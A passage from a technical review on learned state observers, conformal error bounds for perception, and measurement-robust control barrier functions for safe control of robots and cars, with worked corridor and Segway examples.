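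These results favour training with noise, but they do not isolate its effect. None of the observers with fixed rates had all its rates near 0.7, so a well-chosen fixed set might have done almost as well. Training and testing also covered a narrow range of motions. When Miao and Gatsis started another oscillator outside the range used in training, the error became large even without sensor noise.

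An estimator that converges faster is not always more affected by noise. In *Unsupervised Physics-Informed Neural Network-based Nonlinear Observer design for autonomous systems*, Marani, Filho and colleagues (2024) trained a network to supply the correction that pulls an estimate towards the true state. When they doubled the required convergence rate from 2.5 to 5, the mean squared error for the Van der Pol oscillator under 15% noise fell from 0.53% to 0.22%.

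Their error bound suggests why. It is the sum of the slope of the correction times the noise and the network's approximation error, and a higher convergence rate reduces both terms if the slope stays the same. But a faster correction usually has to be steeper, and Marani and colleagues note that a suitable one becomes harder to find. An observer can also be too slow where small errors grow by themselves, as in parts of the Van der Pol system, because a weak correction barely contains them. Strengthening the correction reduces the error at first, but eventually the extra noise outweighs the benefit.

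Engineers therefore need a way to choose the speed from what they know about the noise. *Learning a Contracting KKL-observer with Local Optimal Guarantees* (2026) adds the two settings of a Kalman filter to the training of a KKL observer, one for the expected disturbance of the motion and one, R, for the expected sensor noise. In simulations with a disturbed motion, observers trained with a small R followed changes in the state closely, while those trained with a large R relied more on the motion model. The settings are still fixed after training, so the observer has the same problem as a fixed-gain Kalman filter when the noise changes.

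### A slope limit that depends on direction

A recent experiment shows that a slope limit can also make an observer noisier. In *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design* (Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026), a network learns the unknown part of a system's motion rather than the perception map. The observer predicts the next state from the known part plus the network's output, then corrects the prediction with a fixed gain.

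If the network is too steep, small errors in the estimate can grow from step to step. The usual safeguard is a Lipschitz limit, which caps the slope equally in every direction. In this example, the largest limit that guaranteed convergence was 0.155. The unknown part of the motion had a slope of about −0.7 in one direction, so a network within this limit could not represent it.

That steep slope was harmless. In this direction, the known part of the motion alone carries 85% of an error into the next step. A slope of −0.7 reduces this to about 15%, whereas a slope of +0.7 would raise it to 155%. A Lipschitz limit treats both slopes alike, but an integral quadratic constraint, which the new method uses, can allow −0.7 and rule out +0.7. The method computes a set of constraints that guarantee convergence, and training then finds the combination that best fits the data.

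| | Same limit in every direction | Learned constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in fitting the unknown motion | 0.075 | 0.0000001 |
| Observer gain | 0.252 | 0.105 |
| Steady-state error with sensor noise of 0.021 | 0.0524 | 0.0019 |

Both observers received the same noise. The one with the ordinary limit had a poor motion model and also needed a larger gain, which passed more noise into the estimate. Its gain was 2.4 times as large, but its error was nearly 28 times as large, so the poor model probably accounts for most of the difference in error.

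The result is a reason to avoid uniform limits that are too tight, but the example suits the new method unusually well. It is a simulation with two state variables, and its steep slope happens to be stabilising. The guarantee is also weak. It ensures only that a weighted squared error shrinks by about 0.6% per step, although the observer converged much faster in practice.

### Learned observers for larger systems

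The basic KKL observer assumes a system without control inputs, so it does not apply to a car that is being steered. Woelk, Morris and Tang (2026), in *Neural Luenberger state observer for nonautonomous nonlinear systems*, add a second network that accounts for the inputs. They compared the observer with an extended Kalman filter, which applies the Kalman formulas to a linear approximation of the motion, and with a sliding-mode observer, which corrects the estimate using a function that switches sharply when the error changes sign. Both alternatives used the equations of motion, while the learned observer used only data.

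| Total error | Learned observer | Extended Kalman filter | Sliding-mode observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor, undisturbed | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.054 |
| Chemical reactor, disturbed | 0.063 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Bioreactor, undisturbed | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Bioreactor, disturbed | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.016 |

The learned observer beat the Kalman filter by a large margin only in the chemical reactor. Woelk and colleagues attribute this mainly to the start of the run, before the linear approximation becomes accurate. Under disturbance, the sliding-mode observer did best in both systems. The disturbance entered through the flow into the reactor, not through the sensor, so the comparison provides little evidence about sensor noise. It does support using a learned observer when the equations of motion are unknown.

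A KKL observer for camera images would also be very large. The general theory requires 2n + 1 filters per measured number, where n is the number of state variables. For a car with four state variables, that means 576 filters for a 64-ray scan and 360,000 for an image of 40,000 numbers. If a perception map first reduces the image to a position and heading, 27 filters are enough. The observer then averages the perception map's random errors but does not remove its biases.

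Very large improvements can also have little to do with noise. *Residual-Corrected Physics-Informed Neural Network KKL Observers with Input-to-State Stability Guarantees* (2026) presents an observer whose output map was trained on data with noise amplitudes of 0.01 and 0.1. On the Lorenz system with noise of 0.01, its error was about 94 times smaller than that of an earlier learned observer. On the Van der Pol oscillator, with noise of only 0.0001, it was about 8 times smaller. But on the oscillator, the earlier observer had a lasting error even on clean readings, while the new one was accurate to the limit of the numerical simulation. At such low noise, the comparison may mostly reflect this difference in accuracy on clean readings. The result still shows that an observer can learn from noisy data and be almost exact on clean readings.

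### Choosing by what is known about the noise

An engineer might combine the remedies by training a perception map on realistic disturbances, limiting its slope, and passing its output to an observer whose speed suits the remaining noise. The table gives starting settings, which still need testing on disturbed readings not used in training.

| What is known about the noise | Choice | How it can fail |
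|---|---|---|
| Independent between readings, with a measured strength | Train with noise of that strength and set the observer's speed for it | The strength changes in use |
| Independent, with a strength that varies within a known range | Train on the whole range and use an observer that can adapt its gain | The estimate is poor until the observer has adapted |
| Only a maximum size is known, or an attacker may choose the disturbance | Limit the slope, and choose the limit on disturbed validation readings | The limit is too tight where the sensor responds weakly to the state |
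| Errors persist over several readings | Train on long sequences with the same persistence, and count on less benefit from averaging | A slow error looks like real motion |
| A constant offset | Recalibrate, or add a reading that the offset affects differently | All readings share the offset in the same way |
| Lost rays or other gross errors | Include them in training and use an estimator that can ignore them, such as a median | Too many readings fail at once |
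| Almost nothing | Record the real sensor at known states before choosing a remedy | The recordings miss the worst conditions |

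## How to turn calibration data into a bound on the estimation error

A controller needs a bound on the estimation error to keep a sensible safety margin. Good training and averaging reduce the error but do not bound it. Engineers derive the bound from readings whose true states they know, then extend it to states and disturbances missing from the data, with the help of smoothness assumptions for the states and probability for the disturbances.

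### Bounds from nearby training points

In their 2019 paper, Dean and colleagues start from the training points, where the error is known. If the error can change by at most S for each metre of distance from a training point x_d, then at any state x within a given radius of that point,

error at x ≤ error at x_d + S × ‖x − x_d‖.

For example, if the error at the training point is 0.03 m and S is 0.2, the error half a metre away is at most 0.13 m.

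Engineers have to estimate S as well. Dean and colleagues sample extra states around each training point, compute the slope of the error between each sample and the training point, and take the largest slope, Ŝ. A steeper slope may lie between the samples, so they add a margin. If every nearby state is within ε of a sample, and the steepest slope occurs at a distance of at least τ from the training point, then

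S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the error. With Ŝ = 0.2, ε = 0.01 m, τ = 0.1 m and L = 1, the corrected slope is 0.32. But L and τ are themselves assumptions about smoothness, so the sampling does not remove the need to assume something.

Because the bound holds only near the training data, the controller has to keep the machine there. Let R be the largest error at the training points. Let D₀ be the distance by which the machine would stray from the data with perfect estimates, and let G be the largest distance by which errors of up to 1 m can displace it. Then

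largest error ≤ R + S × largest distance from the data

largest distance from the data ≤ D₀ + G × largest error.

Substituting the second line into the first gives

largest error ≤ (R + S·D₀) / (1 − S·G), provided that S·G < 1.

The theorem in the paper has D₀ in place of S·D₀, but its proof gives S·D₀. With R = 0.03 m, S = 0.2, D₀ = 0.1 m and G = 2, the error stays below 0.083 m and the machine stays within 0.27 m of the data. If S were 0.5, there would be no bound, because each error could move the machine to a place where the next error is at least as large.

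A controller that reacts less strongly to the estimate can have a smaller G, but it usually follows its path less closely. Dean and colleagues show that for some systems the condition cannot be relaxed, because if S·G reaches 1, some error function with slope S makes the system unstable. In their driving simulations, standard controllers took the car away from the training data until the loop failed, while controllers designed with the condition kept it near that data.

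All of this assumes a sensor without noise. With a noisy sensor, the error at a training point is one draw from a distribution, and it may be smaller than usual for that point.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Most results in learning theory bound the average error over many inputs, but a feedback controller needs a stronger guarantee. Suppose a machine's position grows by 20% at each step unless the controller intervenes. The controller subtracts 1.2 times the estimated position, which returns the machine to zero if the estimate is right. The perception map that provides the estimate returns zero at 0.9 m and everywhere outside the range from −1 to 1 m. It is exact at all other positions.

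If the machine is ever at 0.9 m, the estimate is zero, so the controller does nothing and the next position is 1.08 m. The estimate stays zero from then on, and the machine moves to 1.30 m, then 1.56 m, and keeps going. Yet the average error between −1 and 1 m is zero, because the estimate is wrong only at a single point, which has no width. This example is simplified from one in Dean and Recht's *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020). The error of a continuous network would cover a short interval instead of a point, but the average could still be tiny. Dean and Recht conclude that a guarantee for the closed loop needs an error bound at every state.

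Such a bound takes a lot of data. Dean and Recht analyse a perception map that averages the stored positions of training images that resemble the current one. If it accepts loosely similar images, it mixes in positions from further away. If it accepts only very similar ones, few images remain to average out the errors in the stored positions. With the best compromise, their bound shrinks in proportion to

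T^(−1/(p+4)),

apart from a logarithmic factor, where T is the number of training images and p is the number of state variables that affect the image. Halving the bound therefore takes 2^(p+4) times as many images, which is 64 times for a position in the plane and 128 times if the heading matters too. Reducing it to a tenth takes a million and ten million times as many. Dean and Recht point out that many problems in robotics have few dimensions, but even for three the requirement is severe.

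Their analysis includes noise only in the training labels, which are positions measured by a simple, imprecise second sensor. It assumes that the images are an exact function of position. The bound therefore accounts for errors in the measured training positions but not for disturbances in the images, such as rain on the lens.

### The conformal quantile rule

For random sensor noise, a more natural goal is a bound that a new error respects with a chosen probability 1 − α. Suppose a car stands at a known position and its sensor delivers N readings with independent disturbances. An engineer runs the perception map on each reading, computes the N errors and sorts them from smallest to largest. Conformal prediction takes as its bound the error with rank

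r = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give a proof that uses only ranks. Adding the error of a new reading to the list gives N + 1 errors. These are independent and come from the same distribution, so the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1. It is no larger than the r-th smallest calibration error exactly when its rank in the longer list is r or lower. The probability of this is r/(N + 1), which ties can only increase. The formula gives the smallest r for which r/(N + 1) is at least 1 − α.

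For α = 0.05 and N = 99, r is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error, and a new error is within it with probability 95/100. For N = 18, the formula gives 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 errors, so there is no finite bound. A finite bound requires at least (1 − α)/α readings, which is 19 for α = 0.05 and 9,999 for α = 0.0001.

Using N + 1 instead of N matters most in small samples. With 20 calibration errors and a 95% target, the rule takes the largest error as the bound. Using N would give the 19th smallest, and a new error stays within that bound with a probability of only 19/21, or 90.5%.

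The proof needs no assumptions about the network or the shape of the noise, so the rule works for one-sided noise and lost rays as well as for Gaussian noise. The bound is also valid for an inaccurate estimator, but it is large. The calibration readings must be separate from the training readings because a network tends to make smaller errors on its training data than on new data.

### What the 95% refers to

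The 95% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of calibration data. An engineer has only one calibration set, which may happen to contain unusually small errors. Lindemann and colleagues explain that the coverage of a bound from one set is random and follows a beta distribution if the errors have a continuous distribution. For α = 0.05, this distribution gives the following probabilities.

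| Calibration errors | Error used as the bound | Chance that actual coverage is below 95% | Chance that it is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest | 38% | 14% |
| 99 | 95th | 44% | 2.5% |
| 999 | 950th | 48% | almost 0 |

More data make a large shortfall very unlikely, but nearly half of all calibration sets still give slightly less than 95% coverage. An engineer who wants to be 99% sure that the bound covers at least 95% of new errors has to choose a higher rank. With 1,000 calibration errors, the basic rule takes the 951st smallest. Lindemann and colleagues present two correction formulas. The first gives the 999th, and the second, intended for small α, gives the 982nd. An exact calculation with the beta distribution gives the 966th, a tighter bound that is worth the small extra effort. The first formula also gives no finite bound with fewer than about 960 calibration errors.

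### Extending the rule to every state

So far the bound applies to one known position, but in use the position is exactly what the controller does not know. Yang and colleagues therefore construct a bound that holds at every state in the machine's workspace:

1. Choose a grid of states x_j such that every state lies within a distance ε of a grid point.
2. At each grid point, collect N disturbed readings and compute the conformal bound E_j.
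3. Take the largest of these bounds.
4. Add (LpLq + 1)ε to cover the gaps between grid points.

Here Lp and Lq are the Lipschitz constants of the sensor map and the perception map. To see where the last term comes from, take a state x, its nearest grid point x_j and a disturbance δ. By the triangle inequality,

‖q̂(p(x, δ)) − x‖ ≤ ‖q̂(p(x, δ)) − q̂(p(x_j, δ))‖ + ‖q̂(p(x_j, δ)) − x_j‖ + ‖x_j − x‖.

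Moving from x_j to x changes the reading by at most Lpε and therefore the estimate by at most LpLqε, which bounds the first term. The middle term, the error at the grid point, is at most E_j with probability 1 − α. The last term is at most ε.

The corridor with two range sensors shows how the sum behaves. The state is the distance to the left wall, and the estimate is again r1 + k(r1 + r2 − 1.5). A sideways movement lengthens one range and shortens the other by the same amount, so Lp = √2. In this example, the grid points are 2 cm apart, so ε = 0.01 m, and each range has Gaussian noise of 6 mm, as one of the LiDAR units in the MVSim-LIO study had at short range. With plenty of calibration data, the 95% bounds are as follows.

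| k | Lq | Bound at the grid points | Added for the gaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.008 m | 0.020 m | 0.028 m |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.026 m | 0.042 m | 0.068 m |
| 10 | 14.9 | 0.175 m | 0.220 m | 0.395 m |

With k = 10, a car that kept the full margin from both walls would have 0.71 m of the corridor left, and the gap term would make up more than half of the margin. A finer grid would shrink that term, but reducing it to 0.01 m would take about 1,650 grid points instead of 75.

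The whole gap term is unnecessary in this example because the error depends only on the noise in the two ranges, so it is the same at every position. The estimate moves with the car, and the formula counts that movement as possible error. The formula also assumes that the sensor's response always points in the perception map's steepest direction. The 2019 method of Dean and colleagues avoids both problems by measuring the slope of the error itself, which is zero here. The same idea would work under noise if engineers could replay an identical disturbance at neighbouring states, as they can in a simulator.

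For a neural network, the gap term can make the bound useless. Suppose each of 64 LiDAR ranges changes by as much as the car moves, which gives Lp = 8, and each of the network's four layers can stretch differences by a factor of up to 5. The only easily proved limit on Lq is then 5⁴ = 625. With ε = 0.01 m, the gap term is 50 m, while the corridor is only 1.5 m wide.

A finer grid also requires many more calibration readings when the state has several variables. With two coordinates and a heading, halving ε takes eight times as many grid points, each with its own set of disturbed readings. For their corridor car, Yang and colleagues used 12,500 calibration readings, a coverage of 75% and a total bound of 0.34. At that coverage each grid point needs at least three readings, so there were at most 4,166 points. Even if these covered only a 15 m hallway at a single heading, some state would be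 at least 4.5 cm from the nearest point. The bound of 0.34 is then possible only if LpLq is below about 6.5. The bound also mixes units, since an error of 0.1 radians in the heading counts as much as an error of 0.1 m in the position.

Taking the largest of many small-sample bounds makes the result even more conservative. With α = 0.05 and 19 readings at each of 1,000 grid points, each point's bound is its largest error, so the method uses the largest of 19,000 errors. If the errors have the same distribution at every point, a new error at a grid point would exceed that value about once in 19,000 readings, rather than the once in 20 that α allows. Taking more readings at each point makes the bound less conservative.

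### Whether the calibration data resemble real use

The rule needs the true state for every calibration reading. Yang and colleagues assume an "oracle" that supplies pairs of readings and true states, and they suggest using a simulator. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) apply the conformal rule to the largest error in a whole run. They say their method is limited to settings where true states are available offline. On a real machine, the true states might come from cameras mounted around a test area. If these cameras can be wrong by up to 1 cm, adding 1 cm to the conformal bound is enough, because the true error exceeds the measured error by at most 1 cm.

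Independent samples are hard to collect at each grid point. If a parked car records 99 scans within a minute, the scans contain only one sample of any disturbance that lasts the whole minute, such as a raindrop on the sensor. Engineers would have to return to each grid point on different days and in different weather, which few could do for thousands of points. A simulator can draw a new disturbance for every scan, but then the bound applies to simulated noise.

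The noise during calibration must also have the same distribution as the noise in use. If the errors in a single coordinate are Gaussian and their standard deviation doubles after calibration, a 95% bound covers only about 67% of them. The training noise can be different. In their mountain-car study, Geng and colleagues trained the image network on pictures with varying contrast, then calibrated and tested it on blurred ones. Because the calibration images were blurred, the bounds reflected the errors that blur causes.

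### A gap in the grid argument

The proof by Yang and colleagues compares the readings at x and x_j under the same disturbance δ. This is valid if the disturbance has the same distribution at both states. But their model lets the distribution depend on the state, in which case the disturbances drawn at x_j give little information about those at x.

Suppose the corridor wall contains a glass strip 1 cm wide, and the LiDAR loses many of its rays only when the car is level with it. Two grid points 2 cm apart can lie on either side of the strip. The errors at both points are small, so the calculated bound is small, yet the error between them could be a metre. The proposition's assumptions do not exclude this case, because the strip changes the distribution of δ but not the Lipschitz constant of p. The proposition therefore needs a further assumption to hold in general for noise that varies with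 the state. This problem does not affect the simulated car, whose noise has the same distribution everywhere.

One remedy is to move the dependence on the state into the sensor map. Suppose the noise in a range reading is s(x)·ξ, where ξ has the same distribution at every state and magnitude at most 3, and s(x) grows by 1 cm per metre of distance. The proof then uses ξ in place of δ, and the slope of each range reading increases by at most 0.03. For the glass strip, the same step makes Lp very large, which correctly shows that a grid of this spacing cannot justify a small bound.

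LiDAR can violate the smoothness assumption even without noise. When a ray slides off the edge of a doorway, its range may jump from 1 m to 5 m although the car has hardly moved, and no finite Lp holds across such a jump. In their racing study, Geng and colleagues mention this sensitivity as the reason they combined a neural network with a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once.

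### Estimating the Lipschitz constants

Yang and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants in their simulation by sampling, but the grid argument needs upper bounds on these constants. Sampling gives the steepest slope among the sampled points, and the true constant may be larger. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats a value from finitely many samples as a lower bound.

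If a network is steep in only 0.1% of its input space, 1,000 random samples have a 37% chance of missing that region completely. The samples must also include disturbed readings, because clean readings leave most directions in the input space untested.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes CLEVER, a method that samples slopes near an input and fits an extreme value distribution to them to estimate the largest possible slope. This is more careful than taking the largest sampled slope, but the result is still a statistical estimate and does not prove that no slope is larger. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this a soundness problem.

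Proven upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant can be much too large. The product of the layers' stretching factors usually is, so *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) computes tighter bounds by optimisation. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that finding the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. That paper's refined upper bound was up to eight times smaller than its basic one but remained extremely large for well-known image networks.

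An engineer who wants a guarantee from the grid method should therefore choose a network with a built-in slope limit, such as the one Tang used, instead of measuring the slope afterwards. A slope measured from samples gives a reasonable estimate of the error bound, but that estimate still needs testing at states between the grid points.

### Calibrating on whole runs

Engineers can avoid Lipschitz constants by calibrating on states that the machine visits in normal operation. If the calibration runs and a future run come from the same distribution, the conformal rule applies directly. However, coverage is then an average over states as well as over noise. Lindemann and colleagues note that exact coverage for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions.

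The example of the car passing a glass door, from the section on testing, shows the danger. The car's estimator is wrong by 2 cm on most of the lap and by 40 cm during the two seconds at the door, which are 4% of the lap time. A 95% bound calibrated on readings taken at random moments of the lap would be 2 cm. It would hold 96% of the time but fail every time the car passes the door. This is a probabilistic form of the problem that Dean and Recht describe.

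Using the largest error of each run as the calibration score solves this problem, because every lap then has a score of 40 cm. But the controller has to keep a 40 cm margin everywhere. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, that leaves the car 0.70 m of usable width, instead of the 1.46 m it could otherwise use on the rest of the lap.

### Bounds that depend on the state

A better solution is to use a large bound at the door and a small one elsewhere. Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions and compute a separate conformal bound for each, using each run's largest error in that region. If the bound for region i fails in at most a share αᵢ of runs, all the bounds hold at once in at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂ + …) of runs. For an overall failure rate of 5%, the αᵢ must add up to 5%.

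This limits the number of regions. With seven regions and equal shares, each αᵢ is 0.7%, and a finite bound requires at least 139 calibration runs through each region. A smaller αᵢ also makes the bound larger, so adding a region helps only if it separates places with clearly different errors.

Geng and colleagues choose the regions with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random ways of cutting the state space into boxes. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half and creates new candidates by combining and randomly changing the survivors. A candidate scores well if its bounds are small in regions that the machine visits often and early in a run, because early uncertainty grows over the following steps. One version of the algorithm also divides the 5% among the regions.

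The runs used to choose the regions must be different from those used to compute the bounds. Otherwise the algorithm could fit the regions to runs that happened to have small errors, and the errors of a new run would no longer be comparable with the calibration errors. The mountain-car study used 500 runs to choose the regions and 1,500 to set the bounds.

The mountain car is a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and the controller receives the exact velocity. The researchers calculated which positions the car could reach at each of 90 steps if the perception error stayed within its bounds, and a narrower range makes the guarantee more useful.

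*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this work, shows that a single error bound for the whole track is much looser than separate bounds for different regions. With a single bound, the widest range of possible positions was 0.939, more than half the track's length of 1.8. Dividing the track into seven optimised regions reduced it to 0.115. The range depended on where the track was divided as well as on the number of regions. Four regions of equal size gave 0.230, but five of equal size gave 0.520.

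The gap is smaller against a stronger alternative, an existing conformal method that lets the bound vary with the time since the start of the run. That method achieved 0.225 in the earlier study. Geng and colleagues compared their method with it in more detail, also for a simulated racing car with a 21-ray LiDAR. The table shows the configurations with the smallest total range of positions. Coverage is the share of 2,000 test runs in which the perception error stayed within its bounds throughout.

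| | State-dependent bound | Time-dependent bound |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car: total range over 90 steps | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain car: coverage | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area over 50 steps | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: guaranteed distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: coverage | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

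For the mountain car, the range shrank by 21%, but the computation took about five times as long. Much of the extra time went into cases where the possible positions spanned several regions and the software had to follow each separately.

For the racing car, the area shrank by only 0.5%. The time-dependent method's own result varied by more than that, from 2.469 to 2.626 m², depending on how many runs it used for its internal settings, so Geng and colleagues overstate the improvement when they call it significant in both studies. The guaranteed distance from the walls did improve by about a centimetre. The state-dependent bounds also had more coverage than they needed, probably because adding up the regions' failure rates is conservative, so their advantage would be somewhat larger at equal coverage.

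The gain may have been small because all the racing cars started in nearly the same place and drove through the same corner. They reached the difficult part of the track at about the same time, so a bound that varied with time was already large when they got there. State-dependent bounds should help more when a machine, such as a delivery robot, reaches difficult places at unpredictable times.

Both studies calculate safety before the machine is used, so the software can look up the bound for each possible true state. A controller in operation has only the estimate, so it must allow for every region where the true state might be. Suppose the bound is 0.40 m in the region around the glass door and 0.02 m elsewhere. If the estimate is 0.30 m outside the door region, the car could be inside it, so the controller has to use 0.40 m. If the estimate is 0.50 m outside, the car cannot be in the door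 region unless the error exceeds the bound, so the controller can use 0.02 m.

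## How to use the error bound in a safety controller

With an error bound, a controller can choose inputs that are safe for every state within that distance of the estimate. Control barrier functions do this by restricting each input as the machine moves, and planning methods do it by choosing the whole path in advance. With both, a larger bound leaves fewer safe options. The bound also has to hold throughout a run, which is much harder to guarantee than for a single reading.

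### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h is non-negative exactly where the machine is safe. For a car that moves sideways in a corridor 1.5 m wide, one such function is x, the distance to the left wall, and another is 1.5 − x, the distance to the right wall. Suppose the machine moves according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f(x) is the motion without any input and g(x)u is the effect of the input u. By the chain rule, h then changes at the rate

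dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u.

The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −β(h(x)),

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all. If β(h) = κh, then h stays at or above h(0)e^(−κt), which never reaches zero.

In the corridor, u is the sideways velocity, and the conditions for the two walls are

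−κx ≤ u ≤ κ(1.5 − x).

With κ = 1 per second, the left-hand condition is the speed limit from the earlier braking example. Usually another controller proposes an input, and a step called a safety filter solves a small optimisation problem to replace it with the nearest input that meets the conditions.

The filter's condition must hold at the true state, but the controller has only the estimate (*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, 2026). With the 0.3 m error from the braking example, the lower limit becomes −κ(x + 0.3), which lets the car drive into the wall.

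### Deriving the margin

In their 2020 paper, Dean and colleagues solve this problem by making the condition stricter. Write

c(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + β(h(x)),

so that the barrier condition is c(x, u) ≥ 0. Let L_f, L_g and L_β be the Lipschitz constants of ∇h·f, ∇h·g and β(h). If the estimate is within a distance E of the true state, the first term of c changes by at most L_f·E between the two, the second by at most L_g·E·‖u‖ and the third by at most L_β·E. Therefore

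c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − E(L_f + L_g‖u‖ + L_β).

The controller can calculate every term on the right-hand side. If it chooses u so that this side is at least zero, the condition also holds at the true state, as long as the estimation error is within the bound.

In the corridor, f is zero and the input always has the same effect, so L_f and L_g are zero and L_β is κ. The conditions become

−κ(x̂ − E) ≤ u ≤ κ(1.5 − E − x̂).

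This is the original rule with both walls moved inwards by the error bound E. With a bound of 0.35 m, the car may stand still at estimated positions from 0.35 to 1.15 m. At an estimated position of 0.2 m, it must move right at 0.15κ m/s or faster. With a bound of 0.75 m, the two limits meet on the centre line, leaving the car no room to move.

In the braking example, the car was 0.1 m from the wall and the estimate was 0.4 m. With a bound of 0.35 m, the speed limit is now 0.05 m/s, half of what would be safe with perfect knowledge.

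The term with ‖u‖ matters when the effect of an input depends on the state. If a car drives at speed v and its heading estimate is wrong by up to 0.1 radians, its sideways speed is uncertain by up to about 0.1v, so the margin has to grow with speed. This term also makes the optimisation problem a second-order cone program, which standard solvers can solve while the machine runs. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses a different margin for a fixed error bound. Its optimisation problem has a single linear constraint, so the controller can compute the input from a formula without a numerical solver.

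Dean and colleagues tested their margin on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. They shifted the measured pitch angle by a constant 0.2 and set the error bound to the same value. The machine left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the filter that included the margin. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images supplied the position and pitch angle. In the camera test, the largest error with the margin was 0.201, slightly above the bound, so the guarantee did not strictly apply even though the machine stayed safe.

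*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) describes a test on a real Segway that located itself with a camera. With the ordinary filter, the true path left the safe set after 6.7 seconds while the measured path stayed inside. Both paths stayed inside when the margin was added. These single demonstrations show that the margin can prevent such a failure, but not how often it does.

### What the controller demands of the estimator

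The same inequality can be turned round to find the largest error that the controller tolerates. Dean and colleagues prove that a suitable input exists if the error bound at every safe state x is below

½ max{ ‖∇h·g‖/L_g , (∇h·f + β(h))/(L_f + L_β) }.

The first term is large where the input strongly affects safety and its effect is well known. The second term is large where the machine would stay safe without any input. The factor ½ is needed because the controller evaluates the condition at the estimate, which may be a distance E from x.

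Engineers can use this tolerance to decide where to collect training data. Dean and colleagues assume an error at x of at most Lγ + σ/√n, where n is the number of training points within a distance γ of x. Lγ is the error from using points near x instead of at x, and σ/√n is the label noise left after averaging. If Lγ is 0.02 and σ is 0.5, a tolerance of 0.12 requires more than 25 nearby points, and a tolerance of 0.07 requires more than 100. Training data should therefore be densest where the tolerance is smallest, which may not be where the machine spends most of its time.

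The theorem covers one function h at a time. For a single wall in the corridor, it sets no limit on the error, because the car can always drive away from that wall. The 0.75 m limit comes from having two walls.

### The corridor car

The analysis of Dean and colleagues assumes noise-free readings. Yang and colleagues extend it to random noise by updating the input only at certain times and holding it constant in between. If the error at an update is at most E and the car moves at a speed of at most F, then after a time t the true state is within E + Ft of the last estimate. The engineer chooses a margin Δ larger than E, and the next update is due after

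(Δ − E)/F

seconds. A larger Δ allows less frequent updates but leaves less room.

They tested the method on the simulated LiDAR car described earlier, which must drive along the hallway and turn a corner at its end. The perception map was a neural network trained on 400,000 examples. Its error bound from the previous section was 0.34 m at α = 0.25, and they set Δ to 0.35 m. They do not say whether the noise parameter of 2/3 is a rate or a scale.

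In 100 runs of 30 seconds, the car stayed safe in 93% of runs with the margin and in 16% without it. Both versions used the same network's estimates, so the comparison is good evidence that the margin prevents collisions. It is weaker evidence that 0.35 m was the right margin, because the study tested no other value.

The error bound also held at its intended level. During the runs, 75% of errors were at most 0.32 m. Up to a quarter of the estimates may therefore have been outside the bound, but the car rarely crashed. At the maximum sideways speed of 1 m/s, a car 0.35 m from a wall needs at least 0.35 seconds to reach it, so one bad estimate does little harm if the next few are better.

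The theorem requires a smooth function, but Yang and colleagues combine the two walls into a single function, the distance to the nearer wall, which has a kink on the centre line. If the estimate is just left of the centre line, the filter applies only the left wall's condition, although the car may be 0.35 m further right than estimated. Imposing the conditions for both walls at once avoids this problem. Dean and colleagues do this with the two safety functions of their Segway.

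### The guarantee for a whole run

For the time between two updates, the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of at least 1 − α, which is 75% here. For a run with m updates, Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound of

(1 − α)^m.

The paper does not give m for its experiment, but it can be calculated from the reported figures. Each velocity component is at most 1 m/s, so the speed is at most √2 m/s. With Δ − E = 0.01 m, an update is due every 0.007 seconds, which makes about 4,200 updates in 30 seconds. The guaranteed probability of a safe run is then 0.75^4,200, or less than 1 in 10^500. Any result would be consistent with this guarantee, including the 93% in the experiment.

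The 100 test runs support a much stronger claim, that the true rate of safe runs is between about 86% and 97% for the simulated hallway and noise (calculated in the section on testing).

To guarantee 93% with the product formula, α would have to be about 0.000017. A finite conformal bound at that level requires about 58,000 calibration readings at every grid point, more than four times the 12,500 that the study used in total. Counting ranks gives the same number. If the bound is the largest of 58,000 calibration errors, 4,200 new errors from the same distribution all stay within it when the largest of all 62,200 errors is a calibration error. The probability of that is 58,000/62,200, or 93%.

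Less frequent updates would reduce the number of readings needed. With Δ = 0.5 m and the same error bound, an update is due every 0.11 seconds, and a 93% guarantee needs about 3,700 readings per grid point. But the car would then have only 0.5 m of the corridor to move in, and the error bound would grow because α would be smaller.

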